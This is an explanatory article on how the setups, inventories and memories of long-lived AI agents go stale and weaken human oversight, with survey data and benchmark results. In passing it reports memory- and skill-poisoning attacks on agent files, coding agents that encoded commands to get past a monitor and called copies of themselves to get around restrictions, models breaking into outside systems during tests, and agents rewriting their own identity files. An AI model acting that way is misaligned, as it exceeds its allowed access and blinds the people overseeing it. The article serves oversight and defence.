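# Configuration rot in long-lived AI agents and its effect on oversight

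## What long-lived agents are made of and how their setup goes out of date

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading and editing files, running commands and sending messages. Suppose a text file in a software team's project tells the team's agent to run the tests in a folder named `tests` before it finishes any change. If the team moves the tests to another folder and nobody edits the text file, each new session of the agent will still begin with an instruction to use the old folder.

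Configuration rot is the gradual loss of fit between an agent's setup and the world it works in, whether the world changed or the setup did. An item in the setup is *stale* when it was once correct, no longer is, and remains in use. Instructions can go stale, as with the tests, and so can passwords, notes on a customer's preferences, schedules, and a company's list of the agents it believes it runs.

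Configuration rot can occur only in an agent that keeps something from one session to the next. Developers have mostly built and tested agents that take a task, finish it and forget everything, and for such an agent a clean prompt and authorised actions are nearly all there is to check. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that do keep state, and defines an agent as always-on if what it does now depends on state it built up earlier, beyond the current prompt. An agent that wakes once a day and acts on stored notes qualifies, but one that runs all day and wipes its state between requests does not. The agent must also keep its identity across restarts, own durable records that it can change, and use those records in later action. *Long-lived agent* is a plainer name for much the same thing: an AI agent whose behaviour depends on files, memories or permissions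 kept from earlier sessions.

### The parts of a persistent setup

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps much of its setup in plain text, which makes the parts easy to tell apart. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project. By late April 2026 it had more than three million monthly users, according to *ASTELD*, a classification of agent platforms (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). It runs on its owner's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and typically acts with the full privileges of the owner's account.

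The *harness* is the software around the model that loads the agent's files, runs its tools and assembles what the model reads. The model's *context* is the text it has in front of it when it chooses its next step. A text file on disk affects the model's choices only if the harness puts it into the context or the agent opens it while working, so when a file loads matters as much as what it contains. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the folder that holds these files, *System prompt* covers loading, and *Heartbeat migration* covers scheduled work.

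| Part | Where it lives | What it holds | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md` | Persona, tone and boundaries; name and emoji | Every session |
| Owner profile | `USER.md` | Preferences, relationships, active projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| Operating rules | `AGENTS.md` | Instructions, priorities, notes on local tools | Every session |
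| Long-term memory | `MEMORY.md` | Durable facts, decisions, short summaries | Main private session only |
| Daily memory | `memory/`, one file per day | A running log | Mostly on demand, through search |
| Skills | `skills/` | Reusable procedures, some with scripts | A list of skills at the start; the full text when the model opens it |
| Scheduled tasks | Automation jobs | Schedule, prompt, private notes for the job | When the job runs |
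| Credentials | `~/.openclaw/`, outside the workspace | Keys, tokens, login profiles | Not among the loaded files |

`SOUL.md` is an *identity file*, a text file that states an agent's role, character and values. `AGENTS.md` is an *instruction file*, a text file that tells an agent how to work and that the harness loads at the start of each session. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) sort OpenClaw's files by function into capability (the skills), identity (`SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md`, `USER.md` and `AGENTS.md`) and knowledge (`MEMORY.md`). They point out that a skill, unlike the other files, may contain code that runs directly on the computer without the model inspecting it. The model can compare outdated text with what it finds, but an outdated script can run without that check.

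An owner can easily overlook the limits on what an agent loads. OpenClaw truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters and caps the total at 60,000, so a rule past the cutoff is on disk but not in the context. If a required file is missing, the harness inserts a marker and continues, but if `USER.md` or `MEMORY.md` is missing, it leaves the file out. The documentation can also go out of date, since an older copy of the loading page gives the single-file limit as 12,000 characters. In long sessions, the harness also performs *compaction*, replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary so that the session fits in the context.

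The March 2026 version of OpenClaw that Li and colleagues examined kept keys and tokens unencrypted in a configuration file and in environment files. The current guide still places these credentials outside the workspace, and it advises owners to keep a version history of the workspace that excludes credentials and configuration. This is sound security practice, but it means the history shows every recorded change to the agent's rules without showing changes to its access.

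Other harnesses have similar parts. Nous Research's *Prompt assembly* describes a prompt built from `SOUL.md`, the project's instruction files, `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md`. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads an instruction file called `CLAUDE.md`, which Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends using for build and test commands, coding standards, project layout and naming conventions. Claude Code also has a second store, on by default, where the model saves notes for itself, including build commands. The same command can therefore be in both places, and correcting one copy doesn't change the other. Anthropic advises users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting lines.

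### Six questions about each stored item

Memory is only part of what can go stale. Ding and colleagues count as persistent state anything durable that can shape or authorise a later action, including task lists, permissions, credentials, unfinished commitments, audit records and the conditions that trigger unprompted work. They ask six questions about each item, which are easiest to follow with an example, such as a note that the owner of a shopping agent prefers fast checkout.

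*Authority* is who or what permits the note to influence a purchase. *Scope* is the range of users, tasks, tools and dates for which the note is valid. *Mutability* is whether anyone can revise the note, and whether it expires. *Provenance* is which conversation the note came from, when, and which summaries it passed through. *Recoverability* is whether somebody who later finds the note to be wrong can trace and reverse the purchases that followed from it. *Actionability* is the note's type, which ranges from evidence, through preferences and policies, to skills and commitments that the agent will carry out. The survey includes a warning that a preference like this one can, over many harmless turns, become a licence to skip the confirmation step. A test of recall would not detect the change, because the agent would still remember the note correctly.

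The answers also indicate how much a stale item matters. An outdated emoji in `IDENTITY.md` does no harm, but an outdated permission can authorise an irreversible action. Permissions therefore need a clear source of authority and a way to undo their effects.

Researchers have studied how to store such items far more than how to govern them. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it. Fewer touch on auditing (88), authority (72), forgetting (66) or rollback (27), which means undoing state or decisions that relied on it. None of the works reports how often recovery from bad state succeeds or what resources it takes.

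These counts describe only one collection, which the survey calls a scoped map and not a census. A second coder labelled 236 of the works blind and agreed with the first at 0.82 on lifecycle stages and 0.74 on the six questions. Most of the search rounds targeted work on governance, so a careless search is unlikely to explain the imbalance. The share of works on auditing, forgetting or rollback has also risen, from 12% of those dated 2023 to 46% of those dated 2026.

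A person who looks after long-lived agents will find many ready-made ways to make them remember things, but few to find what they should no longer act on. A sceptic could reply that this imbalance is sensible, because most of what agents store is disposable and it is easier to overwrite a wrong preference than to build machinery for reversing it. Ding and colleagues accept this for short-lived state and limit their claim to state that is both retained and consequential. That limit seems right, and the claim still covers credentials, standing permissions and learned procedures.

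### Two routes to rot

Software engineers encountered the general problem long before language models existed. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), Manny Lehman argued that a program in use that reflects some part of reality must keep changing or become steadily less useful. Installing such a program also changes the activity it serves, which creates new demands on it. In *Software Aging* (1994), David Parnas identified two causes of decline: "lack of movement", where the owners leave a program alone while needs change, and "ignorant surgery", where people who do not understand the original design modify the program until nobody understands it. An agent's setup is mostly prose, but it can decay in both ways.

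On the first route, the world, including the harness, changes and the file stays the same. OpenClaw used to read a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, a checklist for the agent's regular unprompted checks. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on a version from April 2026, all driven by an identical `HEARTBEAT.md`. Current versions keep each check in an automation job and do not read the file when they run. An upgrade tool converts supported old checklists into jobs and archives the originals. If an owner later follows an old tutorial and creates the file again, it stays on disk but has no effect. The upgrade tool reports the file's location, but only if the owner runs the tool.

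On the second route, the file changes and nobody checks it. Often the agent itself makes the edit. Wang and colleagues describe how OpenClaw's agent updates its persistent files on its own as it learns from interactions, and the harness loads the results into later sessions. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contains the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change. That instruction is a weak safeguard because the agent may rewrite the file that contains it. Wilson and colleagues gave none of their agents permission to write to `SOUL.md`, because earlier reports described personalities drifting after self-edits. People and upgrades also make changes that go unnoticed. For example, when OpenClaw migrates scheduled checks, it drops a job's choice of model if the agent's policy does not allow it, and the job moves to the normal model selection. The tool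 prints a report, but the change can still go unnoticed if nobody reads it.

*Configuration drift* is an older, narrower term from server administration for a difference between the settings a system is meant to have and those it has. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's workspace guide warned that keeping several workspace folders can cause "state drift", since only one of them is active at a time. Drift is a common result of the second route, but the first route can produce rot without drift. In the opening example, the instruction file exactly matches the version that the team approved. A tool that compares the file with the approved version will therefore find no difference, and a tool that restores the approved version will also restore the mistake in it.

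Deliberate tampering works through the same files as rot but has a different cause. In the attacks that Wang and colleagues staged, an adversary planted false content in an agent's skills, identity files or memory, then triggered a harmful action, usually in a later session. The average success rate rose from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%, depending on which part was poisoned. This confirms how strongly these files can steer an agent, but it doesn't measure the harm from rot, because the attackers chose the content for its effect. Rot also needs a different defence, since reviewing incoming edits may stop an attacker but won't catch a line that became wrong because nobody edited it.

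A change of model can also alter an agent while its owner isn't paying attention. Wilson and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the identity file (`SOUL.md`), the operating rules (`AGENTS.md`) and the model by varying one at a time. Their agents posted for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each. The agent with default settings averaged 92 words per post or comment. With the same model but a different `SOUL.md`, one agent averaged 9 words and another 261. Four agents with the default files but different models averaged between 96 and 216 words, and two of them stayed in a single community, while the default agent visited eight. Changing `AGENTS.md` had more moderate effects.

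The identity file therefore had the widest influence on length, but the researchers had deliberately written very different personalities and tested each with only one agent. An ordinary edit would probably do less. The experiment supports the need to record the model and its version as part of an agent's setup, because searching the agent's files will not explain a change in its behavior if the provider or an upgrade has switched the model.

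### Worse behaviour and weaker oversight

The more obvious harm from configuration rot is that the agent does its work worse, because it follows a rule that no longer applies, relies on a fact that has changed, or uses access that its owner meant to withdraw. Instruction files don't force the model to comply, so it may notice the mismatch and work around it. Anthropic describes `CLAUDE.md` as context, not enforced configuration, and says that when two rules conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. A stale instruction may therefore cause trouble in only some sessions.

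The second harm is to *oversight*, people's ability to know what an agent is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. Someone who opens `AGENTS.md` to learn what an agent can do finds only a description. OpenClaw states that the file's notes on tools are guidance and don't affect which tools are available. The file can therefore describe an agent as having no access to customer records while an old key still gives it access to the database.

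Organisations that run many agents also depend on an *inventory* and a *monitor*. The inventory records which agents, tools, credentials and monitored channels exist and who is responsible for them. The monitor is a person, program or model that reviews an agent's actions for problems, and its *coverage* is the share of agent activity that it receives. If a team starts a new agent without connecting it to the monitor, coverage falls, but the monitor's reports look the same as before because it cannot flag actions it does not receive.

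When a scheduled check in OpenClaw finds nothing worth reporting, it returns a code that suppresses the message, so the owner hears nothing. The owner also hears nothing if the check is in a `HEARTBEAT.md` that the harness no longer reads. One way to tell the two cases apart is a *seeded test*, in which the owner plants a harmless, known problem and waits to see whether the check catches it.

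## Listing the agents, tools and credentials in use

Whoever takes over a company's long-lived agents must learn which agents exist before checking whether their files are right. If an agent is missing from the inventory, nobody will check its instruction file for stale lines or notice that its old key still works. The inventory can also go stale, so someone has to check it against other records.

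### What an entry should hold

Take an agent that drafts refunds for an online shop. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What happens if it is missing or stale |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person in the payments team, and a deputy | Warnings go to someone who has left |
| Purpose | Drafts refunds of up to $50 for staff to approve | A reviewer can't tell whether a $400 refund is a fault |
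| Model version | The provider's exact identifier, and the date it came into use | A change in behaviour after a model switch has no visible cause |
| Harness version | The installed release number | Nobody knows which files load, or how much of each |
| Files loaded | The path and fingerprint of each file | A reviewer may read a copy that the agent doesn't use |
| Tools | Read orders; create refund drafts | A reviewer underestimates what the agent can do |
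| Credentials | Name, reach and expiry date of each key | Staff can't cut off the agent's access in an emergency |
| Log location | The folder or service that receives its records | An investigator searches only some of the records |
| Monitor | The program that reads those logs, and who gets its alerts | People take an absence of alerts for good behaviour |
| Last confirmed | Date, person and method | An old entry looks the same as a current one |

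A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, so any edit to the file changes the code. The entry should give each key's name but not the key itself, because otherwise anyone who stole the inventory could access everything it lists.

No common standard defines what an inventory of agents should record. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists basic questions an inventory should answer: which agents exist, where they run, which systems they can access, what credentials they hold, who approved them and who owns them now. The last two are worth recording separately because the approver may have changed jobs since. The list omits the model, the harness and the loaded files, and changing any of these can change what an agent does while its permissions stay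 the same.

Tools and credentials belong in the same entry because neither shows the danger alone. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical case. A company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity. Someone who reviewed only the tool would have rated it low risk.

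The log location matters most after something goes wrong, when investigators need all the records and may not know where they are. For example, Anthropic missed some transcripts when it first searched for cases of its models breaking into outside systems during tests.

"Last confirmed" should mean the date somebody last compared the entry with the running agent, which may be long before the last edit. A script can refresh fields such as the model, harness version and fingerprints whenever the agent starts, but it can't establish whether the owner still works there or the agent still has a purpose. If the script also renews a single date for the whole entry, an out-of-date owner field will look recently checked, so the fields that need a person's judgement should have their own date.

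The NHI Management Group, which advises on the accounts that software uses, argues in an undated guide that registries fall behind when teams deploy quickly and updates depend on manual tickets. It also recommends keeping earlier versions of each record. An auditor asking why an agent made a payment in March needs to know what access the agent had at the time. The guide gives no data for either point, but both follow from how the records work.

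### How many organisations keep such a list

In the survey behind *The Visibility Gap*, 21% of respondents said their organisation kept a real-time registry of its agents. Another 32% had records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none. Many registries were in separate places, such as custom databases (60%) and the systems that manage staff logins (42%). Only 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person or system in every environment. Strata Identity commissioned the survey, which ran in September and October 2025. According to the news report *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, the survey had 285 respondents, and Strata provides software that coordinates logins and access across systems.

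A larger survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once, yet 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into their agents. If the same people answered both questions, at least half reported high confidence and had also discovered unknown agents. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents and controlling their access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

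The Alliance reads the two figures as a contradiction, and some of the respondents' confidence is probably misplaced. But an organisation that searches well will also find unknown agents, and may be confident because it found them. The press release's headline says that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown agents, but respondents reported agents they had already discovered. For someone starting an inventory, it is more useful to know where the agents turned up: internal automation and scripting environments (51%), language-model platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%), online services with built-in automation (40%), and workflows that developers had made for themselves (40%).

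*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that one large customer of CrowdStrike, a security company, had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 on its computers when it switched on CrowdStrike's discovery tool in August 2026. CrowdStrike's president used the case to introduce the tool. The gap depends heavily on what counts as one agent. If a company approves a single coding agent and 5,000 employees install it, a list of approved products has one entry and a scan of computers finds 5,000, even though nobody has broken a rule.

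For *The State of AI 2026* (2026), Osterman Research surveyed 750 leaders on behalf of AvePoint, which sells data-management and governance software. The share of organisations that couldn't determine whether employees were using unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. Some of the rise could come from respondents who had learned to doubt their own records. For unsanctioned agents, the 2026 figure was 21.1%.

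All of these numbers come from companies that sell a remedy or from surveys that such companies paid for. The survey questions differ, so the percentages can't be averaged into an overall rate, but all the surveys found that incomplete lists are common. They can't measure how many agents remain undiscovered, because respondents can report only the agents they have found and the gaps they know about.

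### Comparing the list with other records

In guidance released by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to an authorised role. They advise organisations to reconcile the registry with live agents periodically, but do not specify how often. They also advise refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in the registry.

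Refusing access to unlisted agents gives people a reason to keep the registry complete, since an unlisted agent stops working and its owner has to register it. But the rule works only at systems that check the registry. An agent that uses an employee's login will still get access, and so will a retired agent if its entry and key haven't been removed.

Reconciliation needs a second source that doesn't take its contents from the registry. Several are usually available, each with its own blind spots:

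| Source | Agents it can reveal | Agents it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Those that somebody registered | Experiments, and agents older than the registry |
| Billing and API logs (records of requests to a model) | Those using the company's keys | Those on personal subscriptions or locally run models |
| Identity-system accounts | Those with accounts of their own | Those using an employee's account or a shared one |
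| Network traffic | Those contacting model providers | Those running off the company network or on local models |
| Scans of computers | Those with recognisable software installed | Those that an outside vendor hosts |

Account lists may often fail to distinguish agents from staff. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* announced a January 2026 survey of 228 professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, paid for the survey. Its chief executive describes agents that inherit people's permissions and work under shared accounts, and such agents look like staff in an account list.

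Before comparing two sources, whoever compiles the list has to decide what counts as one agent, because an agent may start short-lived helpers and a log may record one agent under several keys. The joint guidance recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates, which also makes it much easier to match records across sources.

Suppose a company's registry lists 80 agents, its API logs show 60, and 48 appear in both. The 12 agents found only in the logs are probably unregistered, or registered under another name. The 32 found only in the registry need more care because some may be running now with a broken connection to the logs, and a monitor that reads those logs receives no data from them. Others may be retired or may run only once a quarter.

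### Estimating how many agents are on neither list

The same three numbers give a rough estimate of how many agents both sources have missed. Of the 60 agents in the logs, 48 are also in the registry, which is 80%. If the logs are a fair sample of all the agents, then the registry contains about 80% of all of them too. Since it contains 80, the total is about 100:

estimated total = (80 × 60) ÷ 48 = 100

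The two lists together name 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different agents, which leaves about 8 of the estimated 100 on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

The estimate depends on the two sources being independent, meaning that an agent in one is no more or less likely to be in the other. This will often be false in a company, because an official project tends to get both a registry entry and a company key, while an engineer's private experiment on a personal subscription gets neither. If 30 such experiments are running in addition to the 100 agents, they change none of the three numbers, so the formula still gives 100 when the true total is 130. The estimate is too low when agents are missing from both lists for the same reason, and no one can detect the error from the lists alone.

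Poor records can push the result the other way. If staff fail to match 8 of the 48 shared agents because the names differ, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 120. Retired agents in the registry also inflate the estimate. If 10 of the 32 registry-only entries are retired, the registry has only 70 live agents and the estimate drops to about 88. It makes sense to reconcile names and remove retired agents before doing the calculation.

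A third source can test whether the registry and the logs miss the same agents. If the estimate of 100 is right, about 8% of agents are on neither list, so if a network search finds 25 agents, about 2 should be new. If 10 are new, the registry and the logs probably do miss many of the same agents. A result close to 2 is weaker evidence that they don't, because the network search may miss those agents too. I would treat the two-list estimate as a minimum to investigate, not a count to report to a board.

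### Coverage and OpenAI's figure

A complete inventory also makes it possible to calculate a monitor's coverage, which is the fraction of all agent activity that reaches it. The monitor can count the activity it receives, but the total has to come from another source.

In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads what each agent saw and did, including its tool calls and written reasoning. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI said less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, was not monitored, and that it was working to close the gap. The monitor had caught agents encoding commands to get past monitoring and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions.

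A company can support a figure like this only if it counts agent activity at a point all of it must pass through. OpenAI runs its own models, so it could count requests at the servers that answer them and compare the total with what the monitor received. A company that buys access to models can make a similar count from its provider's usage records, or at a single gateway that handles all its requests. Neither count includes an agent that uses another provider through a personal account, or a model that runs entirely on a laptop. The percentage therefore covers only the activity the company can count, and the two-list problem still applies to the rest.

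A small share of traffic can account for a large share of the risk. Imagine 99 agents that each run 1,000 monitored sessions a week, and one unmonitored agent that runs 10 sessions and can delete the customer database. Monitoring covers 99.99% of sessions, but it may cover none of the agents that can delete the database. Custom setups deserve particular attention because people often build them to do something the standard setup doesn't allow. An overseer should ask for coverage by agent and by type of access as well as by traffic.

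### The Equifax breach

The 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit reporting company, is a well-documented example of how outdated records can disable oversight, although it involved ordinary servers and no AI agents. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reconstructs the breach from company documents and interviews. GAO did not independently verify Equifax's security controls.

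On 8 March 2017 a US government team publicised a flaw in Apache Struts, a common package for building web applications, that let outsiders run commands on a server. Equifax sent the warning to an out-of-date list of system administrators, and it never reached the people responsible for installing the fix. Two days after the announcement, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw in its online dispute portal, where consumers uploaded documents to challenge errors in their credit reports. They confirmed that they could run commands there but took no data. About a week after the announcement, Equifax scanned its own network for the flaw but did not detect it on the portal.

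Attackers began extracting data through the portal on 13 May. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move beyond the portal's 3 databases to another 48. They ran about 9,000 queries and removed the results in small amounts over encrypted connections.

Equifax had installed a device to inspect network traffic for this kind of activity. The device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential with an expiry date, to inspect encrypted traffic. The certificate had expired, so the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. GAO dates the expiry to about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* says the certificate went unrenewed for 19 months. On either account, it was out of date throughout the attack. The committee also found that Equifax had let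 more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

On 29 July an administrator making routine checks replaced the certificate. Inspection resumed, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the portal offline the next day. The attack had lasted about 76 days and exposed the personal information of at least 145.5 million people.

With an accurate owner field, the warning would have reached the right people. With a list of the software on each server, staff could have checked the scan results and seen that the portal was missing. Neither would have guaranteed a timely fix, and GAO also blames problems that no inventory would have solved, including databases that the company had not isolated from one another and a lack of limits on queries.

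The expired certificate is the example closest to agent monitoring. A monitor needs credentials to read agents' logs, and if they expire, it may report no problems. The inventory should list the monitor's own credentials and their expiry dates. Comparing the number of sessions agents ran with the number the monitor received, once a day, would reveal such a failure within a day, even if nobody had remembered the expiry date.

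## Keeping observations and memories current

An agent works from tool results in the current session and notes from earlier sessions. Both can become outdated even when the inventory of which agents run and what they can reach is accurate.

### A tool result is a snapshot

When an agent reads a file, the harness copies the text into the model's context. If the file changes afterwards, the copy stays the same. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, showed this with an agent that maintained the code of an online shop. The agent opened a configuration file and found that orders of 100 or more shipped free. An edit that the agent did not see then lowered the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent said no, although it did qualify under the current file.

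Their definition of a stale observation uses four symbols. R is a resource, such as the configuration file. oᵢ is the text the agent received when it read R at step i. Cⱼ is the context at a later step j, and readⱼ(R) is what a fresh read would return at step j. Then:

stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

An observation is stale if it is still in the context and differs from what the agent would get by reading the source again. In the shop, the context still held 100 when a fresh read would have returned 50. Rereading the file adds a correct copy but doesn't remove the old one, so the context can hold both. Any difference makes an observation stale, even a corrected typo in a comment, but a stale observation causes an error only when the agent treats it as current and the difference matters to the task.

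### How Concord repairs the context

Re-reading every source before every step would prevent most of these errors, but it would take a lot of time and many tokens (the word fragments providers count to measure and bill a model's use). Liu and colleagues built Concord, a software layer between the harness and the agent's sources, to re-read only what has changed.

When a tool result enters the context, Concord first registers it as an observation, recording its position in the context, its source, the source's version and the lines the agent read. Concord can look up this record by source or by position, because it learns which file has changed but has to repair a particular passage in the context.

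Next, Concord watches the sources. For files, it compares fingerprints of the contents and checks whether an edit overlaps the lines the agent read. If the agent read lines 1 to 50 and somebody edits line 200, the observation remains valid.

Concord then has four ways to deal with a stale observation. In the shop example, it could refresh the passage by replacing 100 with 50, annotate it with a warning, suppress it in later prompts, or force the agent to open the file again before continuing. The prototype refreshes the passage in place after a small edit. If the text has changed a lot, it hides the old passage and requires the agent to read the file again.

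To test this, the researchers took 40 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. They altered a fact in a document, let the agent read the altered version, and then restored the original text. An agent that relied on its first reading would usually get the answer wrong. The table gives correct answers out of 40, with total tokens in brackets.

| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
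|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (590,000) | 15 (409,000) | 24 (563,000) |
| An alert that the file has changed | 26 (610,000) | 23 (431,000) | 31 (621,000) |
| A tool that displays the change | 36 (1,079,000) | 31 (663,000) | 38 (903,000) |
| Concord | 40 (503,000) | 40 (390,000) | 40 (525,000) |
| No change to the file at all | 40 (285,000) | 40 (220,000) | 40 (411,000) |

The alert helped mainly when the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 reread a file after the alert in 18 tasks and got 17 of them right. It got 6 of the other 22 right. Concord doesn't leave that choice to the model, which probably explains most of its advantage. Concord also used 46% fewer tokens than the tool that displays changes.

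A perfect score on 40 constructed tasks is weak evidence about ordinary work. The researchers timed each change to fall just after the agent had read the file, so the results don't show how often such changes happen in practice. The agents had no general command line, and the test covered only local files, while a deployed agent may also read databases, web pages and chat messages. The prototype detects only edits made through one patching tool. It would miss a colleague's change to the shipping threshold in an ordinary text editor unless somebody added a broader watcher.

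Concord also doesn't correct the agent's own conclusions. If the agent had already written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" in a plan, Concord would correct the copy of the configuration file, but the plan would stay wrong. The same applies to compaction summaries, which can also drop rules.

### Memories that outlive their facts

Stored memory poses a harder version of the problem, because weeks may pass between the observation and its use. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outdated memory can be worse than none. Their simulated agent learned which tool worked for each type of task, and the researchers later reversed the correct choices without notice. After the reversal, the agent succeeded on 21% of tasks with an append-only memory, which keeps every record in use, and on 31% with no memory. The researchers' own design, TEPA, withdraws a record when recent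 results contradict it and archives it for auditors. With TEPA, the agent succeeded on 95% of tasks, and most of its failures came soon after the reversal, before enough contrary results had accumulated.

These figures come from a fixed program, not a language model, so they don't predict how often a real agent would succeed. Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model on questions about plainly stated facts that had changed. TEPA scored 89% and append-only memory scored 58%, but a simple rule that overwrites the old value with the newest also scored 89%. On questions that required several linked facts, TEPA scored 4%.

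Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, found that language model agents can also do worse with stale memory than with no memory. Their agent, running on the fairly small Qwen3.8-27B, used simulated apps for payments, contacts, email and music. It attempted each task in six sessions, and the researchers changed the databases after the third without telling it. In one example, an agent finds a friend by phone number, repays them and saves the payment details. The number later passes to someone else, so if the agent reuses the saved details, it sends money to the wrong person.

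| Memory | Success, data unchanged | Success after a silent change | Actions on the wrong target after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 69% | 1 of 849 |
| Ordinary search of past notes | 83% | 18% | 143 of 849 |
| Notes with a live check before reuse | 81% | 71% | 1 of 849 |

An owner could easily miss this danger because memory raises success from 72% to 83% as long as the data stay the same, so every early review would show that the memory works.

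The live check stores each note with the read-only queries behind it, such as "which contact has this number?" Before the agent reuses the note, software reruns the queries without calling the model and rejects the note if any result differs. In the first session after the change, the checks rejected all 537 notes that had become invalid.

The researchers wrote those checks by hand for types of task they knew in advance. When the model wrote its own checks for unfamiliar tasks, the agent succeeded 56% of the time after a change, compared with 55% with no memory, though each success cost 23% less. A check can also be too narrow. One that covers only the three most-played songs in a library may miss a song that jumps from tenth place to first.

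### Old and new versions side by side

Sometimes an agent learns the new fact but stores it next to the old one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) contains 892 real facts that had changed, such as the team a cyclist rides for. Ordinary search ranks notes by similarity to the question, and the outdated note "Sagan rides for Bora" resembles "Which team does Sagan ride for?" as closely as the newer version does. On the test set, search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions.

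Murshed then gave a model the top five search results. It answered 56% of questions correctly without dates and 96% when each note included its year. Sorting the results by date but hiding the dates cut its score to 33%, although a second model improved slightly. Adding dates is therefore an easy fix, provided they are accurate and the model can see them.

Overwriting old versions also worked, with scores of about 98%, but the software must first recognise that two notes are about the same fact. When later notes used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", a method that matched full names put the current version first for only 17% of questions, down from 97%. Overwriting also destroys the history an auditor may need, so marking a note as outdated is safer for records that justify payments or permissions.

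Marking facts as outdated helps only if the search uses the marks. In a test on 150 facts, Murshed found that Graphiti, a widely used memory system, correctly marked most outdated facts, but its default search didn't use the marks. That search returned the current version first for 35% of questions, compared with 83% when it was changed to rank valid facts first. An owner can check for this fault by storing a harmless fact, changing it and asking the agent for the current value.

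New information can make an old note wrong without explicitly contradicting it. If a user who told an assistant about cycling to work later mentions a broken leg, the assistant should change its commute plan even though nobody has withdrawn the cycling note. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios of this kind, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55%. When the new fact concerned the same thing as the old one, such as the user's home city, the model recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked directly whether the old fact still held. If the question assumed that the old fact was true, it objected in only 30%. Newer models may do better, but the gap suggests that anyone checking an agent's memory should ask for the current state without assuming the old answer in the question.

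Conclusions drawn from an outdated fact need correction too. *PACMI* (2026) tests chains in which one memory supports a second and the second feeds a decision, so new evidence against the first should affect both memories and the decision. Tracing such a chain requires a record of which memories led to which.

According to *Supersede* (Patel, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run background processes that rewrite stored user memories to keep them current. Rewriting doesn't guarantee that the latest fact survives. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites Patel's finding that when an agent maintained its own limited notes, its accuracy on changed facts fell from 68% to 28% as conversations grew 24 times longer.

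### Rules that change during a task

The rules of an agent's environment may also change after the agent has learned them. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a series of cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. For each case, the model chose one of four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determined the best action, and the model could try test cases to work out the rule. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One relevant factor was replaced by another, and a second factor's effect reversed.

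On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 62. They scored 64% and 48% on identifying what had changed. Leaving the rule unchanged raised the average score across models by only 6 points, and GPT-6 Sol barely improved. Letting the models keep the earlier cases in view raised the average by 9 points. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in gathering evidence about any rule, changed or not. Still, an owner who knows that a rule has changed should tell the agent, because even these models often fail to work out the change.

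### The outdated wiki at Amazon

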